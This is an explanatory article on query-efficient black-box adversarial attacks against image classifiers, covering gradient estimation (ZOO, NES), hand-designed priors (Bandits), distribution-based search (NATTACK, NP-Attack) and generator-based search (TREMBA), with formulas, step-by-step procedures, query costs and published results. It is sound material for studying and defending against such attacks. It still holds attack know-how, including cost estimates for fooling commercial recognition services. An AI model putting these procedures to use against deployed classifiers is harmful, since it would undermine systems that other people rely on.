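# Learned generative priors for query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks

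## Why does a black-box attack need so many queries?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the change is usually faint noise, so a person still sees a bagel but the classifier reports something else. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can make such an image easily, because they can use the weights to compute the gradient, which shows how to shift every pixel value to increase the classifier's error fastest. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. They can only send an image to the classifier (the target model), read the answer and try again, as a customer of a commercial image-recognition service would.

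Each exchange of this kind is a query, and queries take time and often cost money. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that one such service, Clarifai, charged $2.40 or more per thousand predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, an attack of a million queries costs about $2,400, and targeted attacks at the time did take millions. From about 2019, several groups tried to reduce the number of queries by learning something before the attack began. Some trained a generative model, a network that turns random numbers into images or noise patterns, and searched among its outputs.

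### What the attacker is trying to do

An image $x$ has $d$ pixel values (three per pixel in a colour image), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a true class $y$. The attacker wants a nearby image $x'$ that the target model misclassifies. "Nearby" means that some norm of $x'-x$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation bound. The two common choices are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Ilyas and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05, which lets every value move by up to about 13 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale of a standard image file.

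A targeted attack, which must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, is much harder than an untargeted attack, which can produce any wrong label. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, allowed 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most of the targeted attacks could not produce even one adversarial example with 10,000.

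To know whether a change to the image is helping, the attacker needs a number to push down. The usual one is the margin loss, the true class's score minus the best score among the other classes:

$$L(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x')$$

If the target model gives "bagel" a score of 0.6 and its nearest rival, "pretzel", 0.3, the margin is 0.3. An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero, because another class then scores higher than "bagel". *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success within a query budget the same way. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the chosen class's score from the highest score among all the other classes and minimizes the difference.

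Attacks that only lower the true class's score waste queries. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) describe such attacks drifting from one wrong class to another without settling on any. They added a rule that commits the attack early to the leading wrong class, which raised the success rate of random-search attacks on one standard classifier by up to 27 percentage points. Attacks that already used the margin loss gained nothing from the rule, because that loss already compares the true class with the leading wrong class.

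### What the attacker gets to see

White-box attackers have the model's weights, so they can compute exact gradients, and they may need as few as ten to fool a standard ImageNet classifier (ImageNet is a large photo collection, usually sorted into 1,000 classes). *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) compared this with black-box attacks, which then took 10,000 to 100,000 queries on the same kind of classifier.

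Black-box attacks differ mainly in what the target model returns. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities or logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities). A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label, which most small changes to the image leave unchanged. A transfer attack doesn't use the target's outputs. The attacker instead builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a classifier they have full access to, and hopes that the target shares its weakness. This takes almost no queries, but if the surrogate's gradient is no use against the target, the attacker has no feedback to correct it. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, attributed the low success rates of transfer attacks to this lack of correction.

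In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, targeted attacks on the Inception-v3 classifier needed more queries when the attacker saw less of its output. With all the class probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries. With the top label alone, it was 2.7 million and 90% of attacks succeeded, on a smaller sample of 100 images.

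Both kinds of attack have improved since then, but decision-based attacks still need far more queries. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence, the strongest score-based attacks can succeed within dozens of queries, while decision-based ones require thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the decision-based figure at up to tens of thousands. The rest of this section covers score-based attacks because their arithmetic is easier to follow.

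### Estimating a gradient from answers

The obvious approach is to measure the gradient one pixel value at a time. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) did this with finite differences. For each value $i$ it measured, it queried the image once with that value raised by a tiny amount $h$ and once with it lowered by $h$, then divided the difference in loss by $2h$.

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

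Here $e_i$ is an array with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else. The method needs two queries per pixel value. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so a single gradient takes 24,576 queries. For the 299 by 299 images that Inception-v3 takes, a gradient needs 536,406 queries. Gradient descent may need hundreds of these gradients. Measuring each difference from the unchanged image instead of from both sides roughly halves the number of queries, but the method is still impractical.

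Chen and colleagues therefore never computed the whole gradient. Their attack picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates the derivatives for those, updates them, then repeats with another batch. It matched the success rate of a strong white-box attack, but in *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) still put the number of queries it needs on an ImageNet classifier in the hundreds of thousands.

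A crude estimate of the gradient can be enough for an attack if more of its signs are right than wrong. In the same paper, Ilyas and colleagues took the sign of each entry in the true gradient, kept a random 20% of the signs and set the rest at random. Half of the random signs were correct by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. One step in the resulting direction still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

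Natural evolution strategies, or NES, produce crude estimates cheaply. The trick is to stop asking about the loss at $x$ and to ask about its average over a cloud of random points $z$ around $x$. Write $\pi(z \mid x)$ for the density of the cloud. The average loss is

$$J(x) = \int L(z)\, \pi(z \mid x)\, dz$$

Moving $x$ moves the cloud, and $x$ appears nowhere else in the integral, so the gradient acts only on $\pi$. The chain rule for logarithms gives the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it turns the integral back into an average:

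$$\nabla_x J(x) = \int L(z)\, \nabla_x \pi(z \mid x)\, dz = \mathbb{E}\left[ L(z)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(z \mid x) \right]$$

The expression no longer contains the derivative of $L$, only the loss itself, which the attacker can query, and the derivative of a density that the attacker chose. For a Gaussian density of width $\sigma$, each point is $z = x + \sigma u$, where $u$ is standard normal noise. Then $\log \pi$ is $-\lVert z - x \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $x$ is $(z-x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$. So the attacker can estimate the gradient by drawing noise patterns, weighting each by the loss it produced, and averaging.

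In practice Ilyas and colleagues drew the patterns in opposite pairs, $u$ and $-u$. With $b$ pairs the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \left[ L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i$$

The pairing cancels the part of the loss that both points share, which would otherwise obscure the small differences between them. With the pairing, each term in NES is a finite difference like ZOO's, but taken along a random direction through the whole image instead of along one pixel value. After a modest number of these differences, the attacker moves every pixel value a fixed amount according to the sign of $\hat{g}$, clips the result to the perturbation bound, and repeats the process. The median of 11,550 queries quoted above came from this method, and it is about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient pixel by pixel on the same classifier.

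### Why dimension matters

Suppose the loss is close to linear over the small distances involved, and call the true gradient $g$. From the two queries along a direction $u$, the attacker then learns one number, the component of $g$ along $u$. If the attacker uses $b$ random directions that are perpendicular and of unit length (random directions in a space this large are very nearly perpendicular), the estimate is the part of $g$ that lies in the space they span, and the attacker learns nothing about the rest of $g$.

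The size of that part follows from symmetry. Scale $g$ to length 1. Its squared components along any $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, and when the directions are random no one of them is special, so each squared component averages $1/d$. With $b$ directions the total is $b/d$. This total is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, and Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that its expected value is exactly $b/d$. The cosine itself is therefore about

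$$\cos(\hat{g}, g) \approx \sqrt{b/d}$$

A 224 by 224 colour image, another standard size for ImageNet classifiers, has $d = 150{,}528$. With $b = 20$ the cosine is about 0.012, so the estimate is almost at right angles to the true gradient. A step along the estimate lowers a linear loss by only about 1.2% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. In a space of 1,568 dimensions, the same number of directions gives a cosine of 0.11, nearly ten times larger. Reaching that cosine in the raw pixel space would take 1,920 directions per step.

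Using more queries per step does not reduce the total. In the convergence bounds of Cheng, Wu and Zhu, which hold for smooth convex functions, doubling the number of directions per step halves the number of steps, so the total number of queries is unchanged and still grows in proportion to $d$. Classifiers are not convex, so these bounds are only a guide to the scaling.

A better gradient estimator won't reduce the number of queries much. *Prior Convictions* shows that NES is almost equivalent to least squares, which is in a precise sense the best possible method when the gradient could be any vector. To do much better, an attacker needs a prior, which is some knowledge about the gradient beforehand.

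### A smaller space has to be the right one

The increase in cosine from 0.012 to 0.11 assumes that the small space contains the whole gradient. Suppose the attacker searches an $m$-dimensional subspace of the pixel space, and let $\rho$ be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies inside it. The squared cosine with the true gradient is then $\rho b/m$. For a random subspace, $\rho$ averages $m/d$, so the squared cosine averages $b/d$, the same as searching the full pixel space. A 1,568-dimensional space therefore helps only if it holds more than about 1% of the gradient's squared length, which is its proportional share. If it held a quarter, the cosine for 20 directions would be 0.056.

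The search space may also contain no adversarial example at all. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with ZOO. To save queries, they searched for noise at a resolution of 32 by 32 and enlarged it to fit the image, but the targeted attack on a picture of a bagel failed at that size. They addressed this by starting with a small grid and switching to a finer one when progress stalled, using the failed noise as a hint about which parts of the picture mattered.

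Guo and colleagues measured the effect directly by running a white-box attack restricted to low-frequency noise, the smooth, slowly varying waves that JPEG compression also favours. A white-box attack has exact gradients, so any failure had to come from the limits of the space rather than from poor gradient estimates. The attack succeeded on every image with both the full 150,528 dimensions and 2,352, though the mean squared change was about 2.5 times as large in the smaller space. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and on only 56% with 147.

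So an attacker can ignore most of the pixel space, up to a point, but which part they keep matters. Guo and colleagues cite Sharma, Ding and Brubaker's observation that restricting the noise to high frequencies does not bring the same benefit. The case for random subspaces is less clear. *Subspace Attack* (2019) tested them on small images with a limit of 2,000 queries and interpreted the results as evidence that the problem has fewer effective dimensions than pixels. But by the calculation above, a random subspace should not reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient, even when it contains adversarial examples.

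In practice, black-box attacks saved fewer queries than the drop in dimension might suggest. Low-frequency noise halved the queries NES needed and cut those a decision-based attack needed to about a quarter. *GSBA^K* (2025) still samples its noise from a low-frequency space, with 9,408 dimensions instead of 150,528.

A prior can also be a direction instead of a space. Cheng, Wu and Zhu point out that confining the search to a subspace may permanently exclude the best solution, and they analyse an attacker who adds one guessed direction to the random ones. If the guess has a cosine of only 0.1 with the true gradient, its squared cosine is 0.01, which matches the combined contribution of about 1,500 random directions in a 224 by 224 image. The only harm from a bad guess is one extra query per step.

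### From hand-designed to learned priors

*Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, introduced Bandits, the best-known attack built on such priors. Bandits uses two regularities in the gradient. First, the gradient changes slowly during an attack. At successive steps of an NES attack, the gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet NES estimates each one from scratch. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over square tiles roughly preserves its direction, and tiles of $k$ by $k$ pixels reduce the dimension by a factor of $k^2$.

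The attack keeps a running guess of the gradient, stored as one value per tile and colour channel. At each step the attacker

- moves the image a little way along the current guess, enlarged to full size
- draws one random direction and queries the target model twice, once with the guess nudged along that direction and once with it nudged the opposite way
- shifts the guess towards whichever nudge did better, and carries it over to the next step.

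The method's name comes from bandit optimization, the study of repeated choices in which the player learns only the result of the option they chose. Each step uses its two queries only to correct an existing gradient estimate, since two would be far too few to make a new one from scratch.

Ilyas and colleagues compared Bandits with NES in untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 10,000 images and a limit of 10,000 queries for each. These are the results under an $\ell_\infty$ bound:

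| Attack | Mean queries when successful | Failure rate | Mean queries on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandits, step-to-step prior only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Bandits, both priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

In the middle row, Bandits with one prior appears to use slightly more queries than NES, but only because its average includes harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits used 30% fewer queries. With both priors, NES needed about 2.5 times as many queries as Bandits on those images. Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the mean on those images fell from 2,938 to 999, a factor of 2.9 rather than the five reported in the paper's text. Both the results and the baseline date from 2018. Newer attacks have since overtaken Bandits, but researchers still use it as a test case, as Tariolle and Yger did in their 2026 experiments.

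The researchers got these priors without training a model. They noticed that gradients are smooth and slow to change, and wrote both regularities into the algorithm. These regularities are very general and don't describe what a perturbation that fools a classifier tends to look like. A learned prior is knowledge about likely perturbations, images or gradients that the attacker gets by training a model before the attack and then uses to narrow the search. The training requires data, and often surrogate models too, but not necessarily any queries to the target.

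A learned prior can model perturbations, clean images, or gradients. For perturbations, TREMBA trains a generator on a surrogate model, and *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a network trained on earlier successful attacks to propose a starting distribution for each new image. *AdvFlow* (2020) models clean images with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple noise into realistic data, and uses it to look for adversarial examples that resemble ordinary pictures. *Query-Efficient Meta Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network on the gradients of several known classifiers so that it can predict those of an unfamiliar one from a few queries.

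## What changes when an attack learns a distribution instead of one perturbation?

NES and Bandits both change a single image step by step until the target model misclassifies it. NATTACK (Li et al., 2019) instead adjusts a probability distribution over images until a random draw from it is likely to be an adversarial example, then draws one. Li and colleagues designed the attack mainly for defended classifiers. Many defences make the loss jagged or random, and the team suspected that this was spoiling the gradient estimates NES relies on.

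Most of NATTACK starts from scratch on every image, so only a small part of it is a learned prior. Later attacks kept its search procedure but replaced one of its hand-written parts with a trained network.

### Averaging turns a step into a slope

Call the set of images within the perturbation bound $S$. NATTACK looks for a distribution $\pi_S$ that puts all its weight on $S$ and has the lowest average loss there:

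$$\min_{\theta} J(\theta) = \int_S L(x')\, \pi_S(x' \mid \theta)\, dx'$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the distribution's parameters, and $L$ is the margin loss, computed on the log class probabilities and cut off at zero, so every image that fools the classifier has zero loss. The average loss reaches zero only when almost every draw is adversarial.

A one-dimensional example shows why averaging might help against a jagged loss. Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere below $x = 1$ and 0 from there on. An attacker at $x = 0$ who measures the slope gets zero, and gets zero again almost anywhere else, so the slope gives no hint that success lies to the right. Now replace the point with a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average loss is the probability that a draw falls short of the step:

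$$J(\mu) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \frac{dJ}{d\mu} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. With $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, about 2.3% of draws land beyond the step. The average loss is 0.977 and its slope is about −0.11, so the attacker now knows to move right. The slope steepens to −0.80 by the time the mean reaches the step. At $\mu = 2$, about 98% of draws succeed.

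The slope depends strongly on the distribution's width. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the step is ten standard deviations away and the slope is smaller in magnitude than $10^{-21}$, which no attacker could measure. At $\mu = 0$, the slope is steepest when $\sigma = 1$, where it reaches −0.24, and it flattens again for wider distributions. The attacker also needs enough draws. In a batch of 20 with $\sigma = 0.5$, there is a 63% chance that no draw crosses the step, and the batch then gives no information. In a batch of 300, about seven draws cross on average, and the chance that none does is 0.1%.

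Some real defences produce steps like this one. Thermometer encoding, which Li and colleagues attacked, replaces each pixel value with a row of bits recording which of several thresholds the value exceeds. A small change to the pixel often leaves the bits unchanged, but a slightly larger one flips a bit.

### One round of the attack

NATTACK builds its distribution from an array $z$ of normally distributed numbers. Each entry has its own mean, all entries share one width $\sigma$, and a fixed formula turns $z$ into an image:

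$$x' = \mathrm{proj}_S\big(g(z)\big), \qquad g(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(g_0(z)) + 1\big)$$

The $\tanh$ keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, and $\mathrm{proj}_S$ limits the change to the perturbation bound. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 colour photographs, $z$ has 3,072 entries, one per pixel value, and $g_0$ leaves them unchanged. For ImageNet, $z$ still has 3,072 entries, and $g_0$ enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image.

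The search starts with the mean $\mu$ near the $z$ that reproduces the clean image, which for CIFAR-10 is $\operatorname{artanh}(2x-1)$. (The paper prints arctan, but the inverse of tanh is artanh.) In each round the attacker

1. draws $b$ noise patterns $u_i$ and forms the samples $z_i = \mu + \sigma u_i$
2. turns each sample into an image with $g$
3. trims each image to the perturbation bound
4. queries the target model with each image and computes its loss $L_i$
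5. standardizes the losses, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, to get $\hat{L}_i$
6. updates the mean: $\mu \leftarrow \mu - \dfrac{\eta}{b\sigma} \sum_i \hat{L}_i u_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

For a pixel value of 0.7, with the paper's default width of 0.1 and a bound of 0.031, the starting $z$ is $\operatorname{artanh}(0.4) = 0.424$. If the noise for that pixel is $+1$, the sample is 0.524 and the pixel becomes 0.740, a change of 0.040, so step 3 trims the pixel to 0.731. If the noise is $-0.5$, the pixel becomes 0.679, which is within the bound and isn't trimmed. By the same arithmetic, for a pixel value of 0.5, just over half of the samples hit the bound in the first round. So from the first round, NATTACK tests changes close to the largest allowed.

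The update is the same loss-weighted average of noise patterns that NES uses, except that the weights are standardized losses. In the one-dimensional example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the rare draws that cross the step get a standardized loss of about −6.6 and the rest get +0.15, so these few draws determine most of the update. Standardizing also makes the step size independent of the scale of the losses, so Li and colleagues could keep the learning rate constant.

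### How much of this is new compared with NES?

NATTACK and NES both follow the slope of an average over a normal distribution, so they differ less than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe NATTACK as avoiding any estimate of the classifier's gradient. With wide enough noise, NES would also detect the step in the example above.

In practice, NATTACK differs from NES in three ways. It clips every sample to the bound before querying it, so each loss comes from an image the attacker could use, whereas NES clips the image only after each step. It also searches in $z$ instead of in pixel values, and it standardizes the losses. To measure the effect of each difference, Li and colleagues added them to NES one at a time and tested the attack against two defended CIFAR-10 classifiers. One classifier combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training, and the other used stochastic activation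 pruning, which randomly switches off some of the network's units.

| Version of the attack | Success, thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Success, activation pruning |
|---|---|---|
| NES attack | 42.3% | 96.2% |
| + trimming before the loss | 54.7% | 97.7% |
| + search in $z$ | 83.3% | 98.9% |
| + standardized losses | 90.9% | 100% |
| NATTACK | 91.2% | 100% |

Together the three changes account for nearly the whole gap. The search in $z$ contributes most, 28.6 percentage points on the first classifier. On CIFAR-10, $z$ has as many entries as the image, so this gain can't come from searching fewer dimensions, and the ablation doesn't show what else about the transform helps. On ImageNet, where $z$ has about 87 times fewer entries than an Inception-v3 input, NATTACK also benefits from the smooth, low-resolution noise described in the previous section. The ablation didn't cover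 ImageNet, so it doesn't measure that benefit.

All three changes apply even if the attacker does not want a distribution as the end product. The objective does not reward a broad distribution. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) point out that an average can never beat the best single point, so an attacker who can choose any distribution can do no better than putting all the weight on one image. They prevented this collapse by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Their samples were further apart than those from repeated runs of a standard white-box attack (a mean distance of 1.95 against 1.56). NATTACK avoids the collapse more simply, because Li and colleagues chose $\sigma$ by grid search and kept it fixed while the mean moved.

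With a fixed width, the attacker can still draw unlimited examples that are probably adversarial, but NATTACK doesn't guarantee how probable this is. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later provided such a guarantee for decision-based attacks. It counts how many random draws fool the target and computes a lower bound on the chance that a new draw will.

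The shape of NATTACK's distribution is fixed as well. Every entry of $z$ varies independently, so the noise has no structure beyond what the mean and any enlargement give it. Learning how 3,072 entries vary together would require estimating about 4.7 million covariances from queries. Some evolutionary attacks adapt the covariance, including one that the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes.

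### Results on defended classifiers

Li and colleagues tested NATTACK on 13 defences from 2018 and 2019 and on two undefended classifiers. Each test used the dataset and perturbation bound from the defence's own paper. The table gives success rates for seven of the defences and both undefended classifiers. BPDA is a white-box attack that uses an approximate gradient where a defence hides the true one.

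| Defence | Dataset | NES attack | BPDA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.9% |
| Adversarial training with random weights | CIFAR-10 | not tested | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial training with thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 42.3% | 76.1% | 91.2% |
| Training against a generator of perturbations | CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
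| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 45.9% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Random pixel swaps with denoising | ImageNet | 8.5% | 97.0% | 100% |
| None (Wide ResNet) | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| None (Inception-v3) | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |

NATTACK succeeded on every image against six of the 13 defences and on more than 90% of images against another five. The other two both used adversarial training. Against plain adversarial training, NATTACK succeeded on 47.9% of images, one percentage point more than the white-box attack, so it probably failed on most of the rest because the classifier was robust there rather than because the attacker lacked its weights.

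Several of the other results are as informative about BPDA as about NATTACK. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a black-box attack, so having the weights can't be a disadvantage. NATTACK scored 98.3% and BPDA 48.9% on the same classifier, so BPDA was a poor test of that defence. A single algorithm that doesn't have to be adapted to each defence's internals is useful for finding such cases.

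The success rates also come from a very large query budget. By default, NATTACK runs for up to 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 queries per image. That is 18 times the limit BlackboxBench sets for untargeted attacks, and would cost about $430 at Clarifai's 2018 price. When the default settings failed on an image, Li and colleagues tuned the learning rate and sample size and tried again, so the rates in the table don't correspond to any fixed number of queries.

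### What happens under a tighter limit?

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) independently compared score-based attacks on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a cap of 20,000 queries, a ninth of NATTACK's default budget. NATTACK reduced the accuracy of one adversarially trained classifier from 87.3% to 48.6%, a success rate of about 44% on the images it had originally classified correctly. This was close to the rate Li and colleagues had reported, and to the roughly 45% achieved by an iterative white-box attack, which has access to the gradients. NES succeeded on about 25%.

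Part of NATTACK's lead over NES in this benchmark may come from the settings. NES used a noise width of 0.001 in pixel values, while NATTACK used a variance of 0.1 in $z$, which changes a mid-grey pixel by around 0.15 before clipping. Against a jagged loss, NES's narrow distribution has the same problem as the one with $\sigma = 0.1$ in the example.

NATTACK succeeded on 100% of images in its original tests against random self-ensemble, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. In the benchmark, which had a lower query limit, it succeeded on about 44%, reducing the classifier's accuracy from 86.1% to 48.6%. The lower limit is an obvious possible reason for the difference. Another is that a randomized classifier sometimes errs by chance, so an attacker who keeps sampling and counts the first error as a success will eventually see one. NATTACK still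 did far better than NES, which left the classifier with 79.7% accuracy in the benchmark.

*AdvFlow* lowered the query limit further, to 10,000. Under that limit, NATTACK succeeded on 37% to 39% of images against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Attacks on undefended classifiers need far fewer than 180,000 queries. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) compared NATTACK and NES with equal sample sizes and an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05. In untargeted attacks, NATTACK averaged 183 queries on CIFAR-10 and 2,075 on ImageNet, while NES averaged 857 and 3,985. In targeted attacks, NATTACK needed more queries than NES on CIFAR-10 (1,151 against 616) but fewer on ImageNet (14,229 against 33,360). Learning a distribution therefore often saves queries compared with NES, but not always. Bandits' hand-designed priors saved more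 in the untargeted ImageNet test, where it averaged 1,165 queries without learning a distribution.

Li and colleagues' results on defended classifiers are also a little mixed. Against activation pruning, NATTACK used fewer queries than NES only for target success rates above about 80%.

### What carries over from one image to the next?

After an attack, the mean $\mu$ is of little use because it describes perturbations for one image on one target model. The next image needs a new search. The finished adversarial examples also seldom transfer between defended classifiers. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 adversarial images for each classifier on the others, and most of those that fooled one defended classifier failed on the rest. The attacker does keep the width, the learning rate and the transform between images, but these settings and this formula contain no information about what successful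 perturbations look like.

The exception is an optional learned prior, a network that supplies the starting mean. To train it, Li and colleagues first ran NATTACK on many training images to collect pairs of clean and adversarial versions. They then took a network already trained to label regions of photographs, replaced its last two layers, and trained it to predict the difference between each pair in the space of $z$. For a new image, the attacker adds the predicted difference to the clean image's $z$ and starts the search there instead of at a random point nearby.

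Li and colleagues measured its benefit in a single comparison, on an ImageNet classifier defended by random resizing and padding, with 40 samples per round. It cut the mean running time per successful attack from 71 seconds to 48 and raised the success rate from 82% to 91.9%. The time saving may be an underestimate, because the 48-second average includes images on which the unaided attack failed, and those are probably harder. The comparison reports running time, not queries. If queries fell in the same proportion, the saving would be about a third.

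Those figures exclude the work of preparing the training data. Each training pair requires a complete NATTACK run, which uses queries if the attacker runs it against the target model. If query count is proportional to running time, each later attack needs about a third fewer queries than an unaided one. The attacker would then have to attack about three new images per training pair to make up for the queries used in training. Running NATTACK on a surrogate model would avoid those queries, but it would help only if perturbations that work on the surrogate resemble those that work on the target.

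The same trade-off appears in adversarial training. Dong and colleagues found it too slow to fit a separate distribution to each training image, so one version of their method trains a network that takes any image and outputs the parameters of its distribution. This network goes further than NATTACK's starting point because it replaces the per-image search entirely, though Dong and colleagues had access to the classifier's gradients.

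Another option is to keep the search and learn the transform $g$. Bai and colleagues argued that the pixel-by-pixel $\tanh$ was the bottleneck in NATTACK because it does not account for how an image's pixels relate to each other. Their NP-Attack replaces it with the decoder half of a neural process, a network that encodes an image and then predicts each pixel's value from the code and the pixel's position. They first trained the network on clean images, which took about 45 hours for CIFAR-10 and 72 for ImageNet on one graphics card. During an attack, the decoder stays fixed while the attacker adds noise to the code, decodes the result, clips it to the bound and updates the code much as NATTACK updates $\mu$.

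The average number of queries for an untargeted attack fell from 183 to 94 on CIFAR-10 and from 2,075 to 867 on ImageNet. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, it fell from 14,229 to 8,001, but the success rate also dropped from 100% to 98%. With the same number of queries, NP-Attack's learned distribution also produced a higher share of adversarial samples than NATTACK's.

The best version of NP-Attack adjusts 128 numbers for every pixel value, so it searches a space far larger than the image, and its saving in queries didn't come from a smaller search space. It needed 94 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with 144 for a version that adjusts only a code shared by the whole image. Both needed fewer than NATTACK's 183, so the saving seems to have come from the decoder, which had learned how the pixels of an image fit together.

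## How does a generator trained on a known classifier shorten the search?

NP-Attack's decoder was trained on clean images, so it learned nothing about what fools a classifier. TREMBA, which Huang and Zhang (2019) introduced in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, instead trains a generator to produce perturbations that fool surrogate models. The attacker then uses queries to search among the generator's outputs for a perturbation that fools the target.

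Unlike a plain transfer attack, TREMBA uses the target model's outputs to correct a perturbation that fails. This correction needs class scores, so *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, lists TREMBA as score-based.

### Training the generator

The generator has two halves. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ expands the code into an array the size of the image, which becomes the perturbation $\delta$:

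$$z = \mathcal{E}(x), \qquad \delta = \epsilon \tanh\big(\mathcal{D}(z)\big)$$

The $\tanh$ keeps every number between −1 and 1, so no pixel value can change by more than $\epsilon$. A decoder output of 0.5 changes a pixel value by $0.46\epsilon$, and an output of 3 changes it by $0.995\epsilon$. The attacker therefore never has to clip a perturbation to the bound, as they would with NES or NATTACK.

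Both halves train together on a margin loss computed from the logits of the surrogate $F_s$. For an untargeted attack on an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untarget}} = \max\Big(F_s(x+\delta)_y - \max_{j \neq y} F_s(x+\delta)_j,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

and for an attack that aims at class $t$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \max\Big(\max_{j \neq t} F_s(x+\delta)_j - F_s(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

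Suppose the attacker wants the label "tench", a freshwater fish. If the surrogate gives "tench" a logit of 3 and the strongest other class 11, the loss is 8. The loss reaches zero when the two logits are equal, but training continues until the "tench" logit is higher by $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, training would stop once the perturbation barely fooled the surrogate, and such a perturbation may well fail on a slightly different classifier. Huang and Zhang set $\kappa$ to 200, which is so large that training probably never reaches it.

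For ImageNet, the generator was trained against four surrogates together: VGG16, ResNet18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set were split at random into 49,000 for training the generator and 1,000 for testing the attack. Training ran for 500 epochs (passes through the data), so the generator produced 24.5 million perturbations, all of which were evaluated on the surrogates and none on the target model. NATTACK's optional network, by contrast, needs a complete attack for each training pair.

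Four of the encoder's layers each halve the width and height, so a 224 by 224 image shrinks to 14 by 14, and the last convolution has eight channels. The code therefore has $14 \times 14 \times 8 = 1{,}568$ numbers, which is the dimension used in the earlier cosine calculation and 1/96 as many as the image's pixel values. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) gives the same figure. Calculated the same way, the code has 512 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 98 for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

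### Searching among the codes

Once training is over, the generator's weights stay fixed. For each new image the attacker

1. encodes the image to get the starting code $z$, decodes it and sends the perturbed image to the target, stopping if this already succeeds
2. draws $b$ noise vectors $u_i$ and forms nearby codes $\nu_i = z + \sigma u_i$
3. decodes each code into a perturbation, adds it to the image and queries the target to get the loss $\mathcal{L}_i$
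4. updates the code, $z \leftarrow z - \dfrac{\eta}{b\sigma} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i u_i$, and returns to step 2.

This is NES with the noise added to the code instead of the pixels. It is also close to NATTACK's update, with a trained decoder in place of the fixed formula. Step 3 uses the same loss as training, but computed from the target model's scores. With $b = 20$, Huang and Zhang's setting, each round uses 20 queries.

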